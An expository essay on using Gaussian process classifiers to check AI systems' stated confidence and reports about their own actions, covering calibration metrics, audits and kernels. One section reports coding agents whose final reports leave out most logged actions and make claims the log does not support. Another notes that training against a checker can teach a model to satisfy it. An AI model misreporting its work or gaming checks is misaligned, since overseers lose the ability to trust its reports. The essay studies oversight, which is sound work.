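# Gaussian process classifiers as a check on the confidence of AI self-reports

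## What it takes to audit a confidence figure

A Gaussian process classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples. For a new case, it returns the probability that the case belongs to a given class and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. It could serve as a check on what AI systems report about themselves. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, can state how likely its answer is to be right, but standard training does not require that number to be accurate. A classifier trained on past answers marked right or wrong could supply a second estimate that people outside the developer could test.

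Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and writes "90% sure" beside every one. To check that claim, an outsider needs the answers, the stated confidence for each, and a verdict on each answer from some source other than the model. If about 900 answers are right, the results support the claim. If only 870 are right, the outsider has to consider whether bad luck could explain the shortfall. The standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, which for an accuracy of 0.9 and 1,000 answers is just under one percentage point. A result of 870 is more than three standard errors too low, so luck is a poor explanation. With only 100 labelled answers, the standard error is three points, and chance could easily explain a result of 87 right.

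In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) calculated the minimum number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy. They audited typed decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. If an auditor starts with no opinion about a model's accuracy (a uniform prior) and observes $n$ answers without a mistake, there is a 95% probability that the accuracy exceeds $0.05^{1/(n+1)}$. This bound reaches 95% after 58 correct answers, 99% after 298, and 99.5% after 597. Every mistake raises the number required.

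### The terms of an audit

A *self-report* is any statement an AI system makes about itself, including how sure it is of an answer and what it did ("I ran the tests and they passed"). *Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that a model writes in its output. A *score* is a separate classifier's probability that a particular output or report is correct. The *auditor* is anyone outside the system who tests whether stated confidence or a score matches the facts, using an *audit set* of labelled cases held out from training.

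An auditor also has to know the formula behind a confidence figure. Brom and Weigang compared Laya, a model with downloadable weights, and Jev, which customers can reach only through the vendor's interface. Laya's "answer confidence" is the probability of the top option. Jev's "confidence" is the same probability rescaled so that an even spread over the options gives zero. With five options and a top probability of 0.90, Jev's formula gives 0.875.

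The *correctness label* is the verdict, right or wrong, on each answer. A script can produce it for multiple-choice questions, but free text is harder. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a study of models that forecast news events, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question whose recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model that writes "the FBI". String matching would mark the model wrong, so they had another language model judge whether the two answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that correctness and confidence both become harder to define when many different answers would be acceptable. Labelling mistakes also distort the result. If a judge gets 3% of verdicts wrong in each direction, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 87.6% of the time, and an accurate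 confidence figure of 90% will look like overconfidence.

An auditor can do all of this from text alone, but looking inside the model takes more access. Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, the activations, which is the layer's *representation* of the input. A *probe* is a small model trained on these vectors to predict a property of the input or the output, without changing the large network. The simplest probe that Sarfati and colleagues use averages the vectors over all the tokens (word fragments) of a text, then takes a weighted sum of the entries and adds a constant. Training sets the weights so that this score predicts whether the forecast was correct.

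### Calibration

The count in the opening example tested *calibration*, the agreement between stated probability and frequency. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined it in 1982 with weather forecasters in mind: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, 30% should happen in the long run. With $C$ for the confidence,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

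Language models often fail this test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that they tend to do worse on it after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, as Brom and Weigang stress. An audit can establish that answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten, but not that 90% was the right number for question 417. The result also depends on which answers are counted. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are about history, with 480 right, and 500 are about chemistry, with 420 right. The total is 900 and the calibration looks perfect, but a chemist who relies on the model gets right answers only 84% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a confidence figure is calibrated only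 with respect to a set of cases, and can be calibrated on the whole set while being far off on parts of it. Brom and Weigang measured something similar across languages. They set a threshold on Jev's confidence so that at least 95% of the English answers above it would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales.

Real models write many different numbers, and no finite audit set holds enough answers at each exact value. So auditors sort answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, an estimate that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. This is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

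$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence there. Take a model that writes 95% beside 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 60% beside 400 answers, of which 260 are right. Where it writes 95% its accuracy is 90%, and where it writes 60% its accuracy is 65%. Both gaps are five points, so the ECE is 0.05. The absolute value matters here. Average confidence over all 1,000 answers is 81% and overall accuracy is 80%, so a comparison of the two averages would have missed nearly all of the error.

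Expected calibration error (ECE) is easy to misuse because its value depends on the choice of bins. It comes out too high when bins hold few answers, since the measured accuracy in a small bin differs from the true accuracy by chance. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 90% confidence, bins of 20 answers will show an average gap of about five percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

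The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the model in the example gets 0.1475. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$ and the stated figure is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

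which is smallest when $p = q$. Nobody can lower their expected penalty by shading the number up or down. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

### Discrimination

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any individual case. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and every answer is assigned 80% confidence. All the answers land in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero. Matta and colleagues use this argument to show that calibration cannot be the only criterion. Foster and Hart give a weather example in *Calibeating*. Rain falls every other day, and one forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, always correctly, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively.

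What the constant forecast lacks is *discrimination*, the ability to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and write $C^+$ and $C^-$ for their confidences. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example above, 540 of the 800 right answers have 95% confidence and 140 of the 200 wrong ones have 60%, so a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.675 × 0.7 = 0.4725. Ties have probability 0.43 and count half, which brings the AUROC to 0.69. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

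Here are four ways of attaching confidence to the same 1,000 answers, 800 of them right:

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 95% to 600 answers (540 right), 60% to 400 (260 right) | 0.05 | 0.148 | 0.69 |
| 60% to each right answer, 50% to each wrong one | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1.00 |
| 100% to each right answer, 0% to each wrong one | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

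The 60/50 forecaster has by far the worst ECE in the table, but an auditor with labels could easily fix it by replacing 60% with 100% and 50% with 0%. No such replacement can make the constant 80% separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer.

When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding low-confidence answers also removes many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many by simulating a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the share of correct answers withheld falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The paper puts published results on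 realistic factual questions at roughly 0.70 to 0.85. Brom and Weigang measured 0.80 to 0.96, but their models choose from a short list of options, which is easier than recalling an obscure fact.

People disagree about whether discrimination or calibration deserves priority. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls AUROC, which measures discrimination, less interpretable and less useful for deployment. The answer seems to depend on how the confidence figure is used. Filtering out errors requires good ranking, while weighing costs requires calibration. For example, if a wrong automatic action costs 100 and a human review costs 5, the lowest-cost rule is to act without review when confidence is above 1 − 5/100 = 95%. Brom and Weigang's proof of that rule assumes calibration.

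An audit should therefore report both discrimination and calibration, but this often doesn't happen. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review of prediction models in which 63% had a figure for discrimination and only 36% had one for calibration. According to Matta and colleagues, research on language models instead uses calibration as its main criterion.

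### Two sources of uncertainty

The term $q(1-q)$ in the Brier calculation is a penalty that remains even when the forecaster states exactly the right probability. It reflects *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the outcome itself. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might reasonably answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

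A single probability does not show this difference. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that a model's answer is right from the record of similar past answers. If half of those answers were right, the estimate is 50% whether the record holds two answers or 100. But starting from a uniform prior, the standard deviation around the estimate is 22 percentage points with two answers and 5 with 100.

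*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) describes a probe that distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. In the paper's illustration, the probe is trained on two examples that lie close together in the representation but have opposite labels. For a new input near them, the distribution of possible probabilities is concentrated around 0.5 because the evidence conflicts. For an input far away, the average is also 0.5, but the distribution is concentrated near 0 and near 1. The probe has no relevant evidence there, so it falls back on its starting assumption, in this case that most inputs clearly belong to one class or the other.

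The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it uses. In self-reports, whether a factual answer is right is usually already settled, so "aleatoric" describes the mixture of right and wrong answers among cases that look alike to the classifier. A more detailed description of each case could reduce this uncertainty.

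### The proposal as an argument

The argument for using a Gaussian process classifier to check AI self-reports has four premises and a conclusion.

1. There are cases in which somebody can establish whether an AI system's self-report was true.
2. A Gaussian process classifier trained on those cases gives calibrated probabilities that new reports are true.
3. The marginal likelihood picks the classifier's kernel soundly. (The kernel is the function that says how strongly the classifier expects two inputs to behave alike. The marginal likelihood is the probability a model gave to the observed labels before learning from them.)
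4. Distance in the network's representation tracks relevant difference between cases, so the latent variance, the classifier's remaining uncertainty at one input before it converts its estimate into a probability, warns of unfamiliar cases.

The classifier's score, read together with its latent variance, is a confidence figure that an auditor can check without relying on the AI system's self-report.

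Premises 1 and 2 would be enough if an auditor only saw cases like those in the training data. Premise 3 is needed because a developer who chooses the kernel by hand could pick whichever one makes the system look most reliable. Premise 4 covers cases that the labelled data do not represent. Good calibration on the audit set does not show whether the scores for these cases are reliable, so the auditor needs some signal that a score is based on little relevant data.

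## What an AI system's report about itself can be checked against

The argument's first premise is that somebody can establish whether a self-report was true. The rest depends on this because a classifier learns from labelled cases, and an auditor needs more of them to test its calibration. If nobody can find out whether a kind of report is true, nobody can train or test a classifier on it.

Some self-reports are much easier to check than others. When a model writes "90% sure" beside an answer, an auditor can check the answer. When a coding agent writes that it ran the tests, the auditor can look at a log of its commands. But when a chatbot rates its happiness at 7 out of 9, there is no agreed way to check the rating.

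### Confidence in an answer

Confidence reports are the easiest self-reports to check, and several groups tested them on current models in 2026. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. On MMLU-Pro, each model had to give the letter of an option, a justification of at most 30 words, and its probability of being correct as a whole number from 1 to 100.

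Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but the confidence numbers were poor estimates of the probability of being correct. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated model on MMLU-Pro, had an average confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, and the largest gap for any model was 59.6 points. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

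Miscalibrated confidence can still be useful to an auditor who wants to know a model's overall accuracy and can only afford to label a few hundred answers. Choi and colleagues use it to sort the answers into groups, or strata, and for nothing else:

1. Sort the answers into five bands of stated confidence, each 20 points wide, and merge neighbouring bands until each holds at least 25 answers.
2. Divide the labelling budget among the bands.
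3. Draw that many answers at random from each band and find out which are right.
4. Multiply the accuracy found in each band by the band's share of all answers, and add up the results.

If $\pi_j$ is the share of answers in band $j$ and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy among the labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j \hat\theta_j.$$

For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 800 with stated confidence above 80% and 200 below. The auditor labels 50 from each band and finds 45 right in the upper band and 25 in the lower. That makes 70 of the 100 labelled answers right, but low-confidence answers are half of this sample and only a fifth of the whole set. Weighting each band by its share of the whole set gives an estimated accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The estimate would be the same whether the model had stated 99% or 81% for the answers in the upper band, because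 the stated confidence is used only to sort answers into bands.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure by simulation. They had the right answer to every question, so they could draw 5,000 random audits and compare the estimates with the true accuracy, which for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro was 80.5%. When they split 200 labels equally among the bands, the typical (root mean square) error was 4.6 percentage points, because a few bands held most of the answers and got too few labels. When they allocated labels in proportion to the size of each band, the error fell to 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helps a little with proportional allocation, but equal allocation is worse than not sorting.

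The procedure also comes with a guarantee that does not depend on calibration. Let $n_j$ be the number of labels in band $j$, and let $V = \sum_j \pi_j^2/n_j$. Then Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P\bigl(|\hat\theta - \theta| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2\epsilon^2/V}.$$

With proportional allocation, $V$ is one over the total number of labels, so 738 labels are enough to estimate the true accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% probability. In the simulations, large errors were rarer than this bound allows.

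This kind of audit needs only text and verdicts, but it gives a single accuracy for a whole set of answers. The proposed classifier would use the same kind of verdicts as labels to estimate a probability for each answer.

The labels can be much harder to get than on a multiple-choice test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model settled only 9 of them, or 10%. Assigning 50% to every conjecture would have given a better Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.351). The ranking was more useful, since the model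 settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75% but only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though with nine successes its standard error is about 0.1.

Here a "right" label required both a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts and a check that the formal statement matched the conjecture. The researchers excluded two other answers that were correct only because the problem as written left out a condition. A "wrong" label meant the model had not settled the conjecture in about three weeks of work, so a longer attempt could have changed the label.

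### How the question affects the number

An auditor also has to decide how to ask for confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters, using 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They dropped one disputed question and corrected seven faulty verdicts. The confidence that the models wrote alongside their answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, although DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

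The researchers then kept every answer fixed and asked about it again in different words. One new version asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and another asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The reported probability moved by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold in either direction. If a company sends every answer below 80% to a human reviewer, rewording the question would change whether those answers are reviewed.

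Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found much greater instability in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the choice format, a right answer scored one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence in the numerical format.

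The two results are compatible. The Qwen models are small and older, and the three formats differ more than the rewordings that Meyer and colleagues tried. The numerical answers also had little room to vary, because 87% were 90 or higher. But both results mean that an auditor has to treat the wording of the question as part of the system under test, because a calibration result for one wording may not hold for another.

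A different approach uses the model's probabilities for its next token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced *P(True)*. The model answers a question. The researcher then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to option A. This probability doesn't appear in the model's written output, so the researcher needs access to the token probabilities.

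Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With worked examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and discrimination improved when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the same question. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked for P(True) as a written number in a second call. It ranked Sonnet's answers slightly better than the original stated confidence did (AUROC 0.959), but it was too low for DeepSeek, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right.

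P(True) is still the model's assessment of its own answer, so an auditor would check it the same way as stated confidence, by comparing it with verdicts from a source other than the model.

### Claims about conduct and computation

To check an AI agent's account of what it did, an auditor needs a record that the agent did not write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses such a record for 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The software that runs the agents logged their 355,942 actions (reading a file, editing it, running a command). A script can search the log for any file that a report names. It can also check a negative claim such as "I did not modify the config", which is true if no logged action touched that file.

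The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A second model, trying to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, recovered roughly a fifth of the log. These figures were about the same whether or not a human later had to correct the work. Leaving things out does not make a report false, and a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. But omissions limit what the proposal can do, because a classifier trained to predict whether claims are true gives no score to an action that the report leaves out.

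Labelling the claims was also difficult. Many didn't name a file or command, so the researchers had a language model decide whether the log supported them. To test the model, they coded 99 of the claims by hand. They found 63 that the log did not support, and the model had accepted 37 of these. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often the agents made false claims. Choi and colleagues had a related problem when they used one model to judge another's answers. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed, counting those used to measure its own errors, in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro.

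Some claims are about what a model will do. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) asked models to predict, for example, the fifth word of their own response to a prompt, without first writing the response or reasoning step by step. The label is easy to get by running the prompt and reading the fifth word. The models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), so a self-report can contain information that an outside observer with the same prompt lacks.

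Claims about what happens inside a network are harder to check because ordinary logs don't record it. An experimenter can get around this by causing the event that the model is asked about. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered a model's activations while it processed a test question, then asked whether its computation had changed. In *sham* trials, Ferrara altered nothing but still asked about a change. Without these trials, a model that always answers yes would seem to detect every intervention. One tested model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reported a change in 95% of the real trials and 90% of the sham ones.

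None of the eight models could reliably tell the real interventions from the sham ones. For the two models Ferrara tested most heavily, the AUROC over 11,216 pairs of trials was 0.5007, and the analysis ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.0015.

This could have meant that the interventions left no usable trace or that the test was too insensitive, so Ferrara checked both. A linear probe on the activations detected the intervention in 96% of held-out cases for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75% for Mistral, against 50% for guessing. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of the Qwen model to report this kind of intervention. It answered correctly on all 100 real trials and all 100 sham trials, with interventions that were not in its training data. The information was therefore available inside the network, and the test could register a correct report.

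Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without this fine-tuning answered "no change" in every trial that produced a usable report, 94 real and 96 sham, so its yes-or-no report contained no information about the intervention. Its stated confidence in that answer, however, averaged 86% in sham trials and 62% in real ones. Used as a detector, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.572 to 0.723. This was the highest value among the eight models, so the true figure is probably a little lower. The intervention may simply have disturbed whatever produces the confidence number, so the experiment doesn't show that the model noticed a change through introspection. An auditor can use the number in either case, if there are labels to show what it predicts.

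Experiments like this can produce as many labels as the experimenter wants, but the labels only cover deliberate changes. A classifier trained on them would learn to recognise those changes and might not recognise faults that arise in a network on their own.

### States without an agreed test

No comparable procedure exists for a report such as "I am happy". Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared models' ratings of their own states with the best internal measure they could build. For each of eight models, they collected some responses written under an instruction to be happy and others under an instruction to be sad, and made a probe from the difference between the average activations. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. They then asked the models to rate themselves from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 conversations, and read the probes before and after the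 question.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. Even in the combinations of model and concept with a clear positive relationship, the earlier reading explained only 2% of the variation in the rating, compared with 14% for the reading taken after the question. Asking the question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. The ratings were also not very specific, since a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own concept than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations.

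Pushing a model's activations along the "happy" direction usually raised its happiness rating, so the ratings are not arbitrary. But when the rating and the probe disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion the text expresses, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences. A classifier trained to predict the probe reading could be perfectly calibrated for that reading without giving the probability that the model is happy.

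Premise 1 therefore fails for these reports. It holds for confidence in answers and for claims about logged actions, future outputs and deliberate interventions, although the labels can take a lot of work to obtain. An auditor's questions also can't affect what a confidence report is checked against, which is whether an answer the model has already given is correct.

### Whether a score is a self-report

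An obvious objection to the proposal is that a score from a separate classifier can't be a better self-report, because the AI system didn't report it.

Kadavath and colleagues' second measure, *P(IK)*, is the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question, counted how many were right, and trained the model together with an added output to predict the result from the question alone. P(IK) therefore comes from training on labels, like the score from the proposed Gaussian process classifier, although its name suggests a self-report. Like other trained classifiers, it can perform worse on tasks that differ from its training data. After training only on trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

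A score can be accurate without using anything specific to the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. On most sets of factual questions, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did about as well as the probe at the first layer where it was informative, so a score like this may mainly measure which questions are hard.

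But the argument's conclusion requires only a confidence figure that an auditor can check, whatever its source. The objection does rule out replacing the report with the score and still calling the result a self-report. The report and the score are separate pieces of evidence about the same answer, and they can disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. If stated confidence partly measures commitment, it will sometimes differ from a score trained on correctness, even when both are working normally.

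An invented example shows what combining stated confidence with the classifier's score can add. Of 1,000 answers, 800 are right. Stated confidence is high for 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, while the classifier's score is high for 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The two measures are independent within each group.

| Stated confidence | Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
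|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 576 | 36 | 94% |
| High | Low | 144 | 84 | 63% |
| Low | High | 64 | 24 | 73% |
| Low | Low | 16 | 56 | 22% |

An auditor who had only the stated confidence would see 840 high-confidence answers, of which 86% are right. The Gaussian process classifier's score splits them into a group of 612, of which 94% are right, and a group of 228, of which 63% are right.

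When both figures are high, the auditor has better reason to trust the answer. How much better depends on the independence I built into the example, which real systems may lack. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) presents a method for training reasoning models to state the confidence that a calibrated probe computes from their activations. This may well improve the stated numbers, but their agreement with the probe is then no longer separate evidence. If the report in the example copied the score, both figures would be high for 700 answers, and 91% of those answers would be right, the same as with the score alone. More generally, training a model against a checker can teach it to satisfy the checker instead of reporting accurately.

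Both figures can also be high because the system makes the same mistake consistently. *DECK* (2026), a classification of language model errors, calls a wrong answer "entrenched" when a model repeats it in every sample with high token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues found that four of DeepSeek's nine errors recurred in all three further attempts. Neither confidence nor consistency reveals such errors, so the auditor needs a verdict from outside the system.

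The proposal is meant to catch reports that combine high stated confidence with a low score, and there are real examples. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right only 44% of the time. Scores from a probe on the same model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated figures. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% as the researchers degraded the images, even in poor light, where only 22% of its answers were right. A measure of its internal confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.99.

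However, a low score does not always mean that a confident answer is wrong. In the invented example, 63% of the answers with high confidence and a low score are right. A low score may also mean that the classifier has seen few similar cases, which the latent variance is supposed to reveal. It is sensible to have somebody check such answers.

When a model states low confidence but the classifier's score is high, the model may just be underconfident, as DeepSeek was when Meyer and colleagues asked it for P(True). But its report may also reflect something the classifier's inputs leave out, such as an ambiguity in the question. Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than outsiders did, which makes this a real possibility. An auditor who discards the report whenever the score is high would lose this information.

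The simplest case to act on is when both figures are low, because withholding the answer or sending it for review loses little. In the example, doing so would stop 56 of the 200 wrong answers, but also 16 right ones.

The percentages in a real table like this have to come from labeled answers. The stratified procedure of Choi and colleagues can estimate them, using the four combinations of confidence and score as strata. Proportional allocation works well for estimating overall accuracy but gives small groups few labels. Out of 200 labels, about 18 would go to the 88 answers with low confidence and a high score, so the standard error of their accuracy would be about ten percentage points. An auditor who cares about the disagreements should label more of them, then weight each group by its share of all answers when estimating overall accuracy.

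## How a Gaussian process classifier produces a probability

To compute a score, a Gaussian process classifier needs labelled cases, a kernel and a rule for turning an unbounded number into a probability. Each case has a vector $x$ describing it and a label $y$, which is +1 if the self-report was right and −1 if it was wrong. The vector might hold a model's averaged activations, or just one number, such as the share of repeated answers that agree.

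A Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of a range of functions that could explain the labels, counting the better-fitting ones more heavily, whereas a simple linear probe bases every prediction on one set of weights. If the functions' predictions for a new case vary widely, the labels contain little information about that case.

### The prior over functions

The *latent function* $f$ assigns an unbounded number to every case. High values mean that the report is probably right, and low values that it is probably wrong. Before it has any labels, the classifier treats $f$ as a random draw from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the values of $f$ at any finite list of cases have a joint Gaussian distribution:

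$$\bigl(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\bigr) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, K), \qquad K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j).$$

This means that a computer can work with $n$ numbers and an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ instead of storing a whole function. The kernel $k$ gives the entries of $K$. The value $k(x, x)$ is the variance of $f$ at one case, and $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between two cases. Suppose two cases each have a variance of 25, and their covariance is 15. If $f$ is 5 at the first case, the expected value at the second rises from 0 to 3.

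The zero in the formula is the prior mean, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The classifier in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, also assumes a prior mean of zero, according to the library's *Gaussian Processes* documentation. So even if 90% of a system's reports are right, that classifier will fall back to 50% for a case unlike any in its training data. A developer who wants a different fallback has to use a nonzero prior mean.

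### The kernel

The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), calls the kernel the crucial ingredient because it encodes the assumptions about the function being learned. According to Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook*, some Gaussian process software has no default kernel because the choice determines almost everything about how the model generalises.

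The most widely used choice is the *squared exponential* kernel. For two cases a distance $r$ apart,

$$k(r) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of $f$ at any single case, and $\ell$ is the length scale. If $\ell$ is tiny, the classifier treats every case as unrelated to the others, so the labels don't affect its predictions for new cases. If $\ell$ is huge, the classifier treats all cases as alike and can learn little beyond an overall success rate.

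Functions drawn with this kernel are extremely smooth. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein's argument that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, and his recommendation of the *Matérn* family instead. This family has an extra setting, $\nu$, for the roughness of the function. Rasmussen and Williams think that 3/2 and 5/2 may be the most useful values in machine learning. For $\nu = 3/2$ the kernel is

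$$k(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right).$$

Dividing by $\sigma_f^2$ gives the correlation between the values of $f$ at two cases:

| Distance | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 5/2 | Matérn, ν = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length scale | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Two length scales | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Three length scales | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.034 |

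The *linear* kernel, $k(x, x') = \sigma_0^2 + x \cdot x'$, depends on the dot product of the two vectors rather than the distance between them. Using it amounts to assuming that $f(x) = b + w \cdot x$, with independent Gaussian priors on the constant $b$ and on each weight in $w$. A classifier with this kernel is therefore a Bayesian version of the linear probe, which gives a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The prior variance of $f$ grows with the length of $x$. To give every case the same prior variance, Wang and colleagues append a 1 to each activation vector in their Gaussian process probe and use a constant times the cosine of the angle between the extended vectors as the kernel.

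### From labels to a posterior

A *link function* converts the latent value into a probability. The two common choices are the logistic sigmoid and the probit, which is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian:

$$s(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}, \qquad \Phi(f) = \int_{-\infty}^{f} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt.$$

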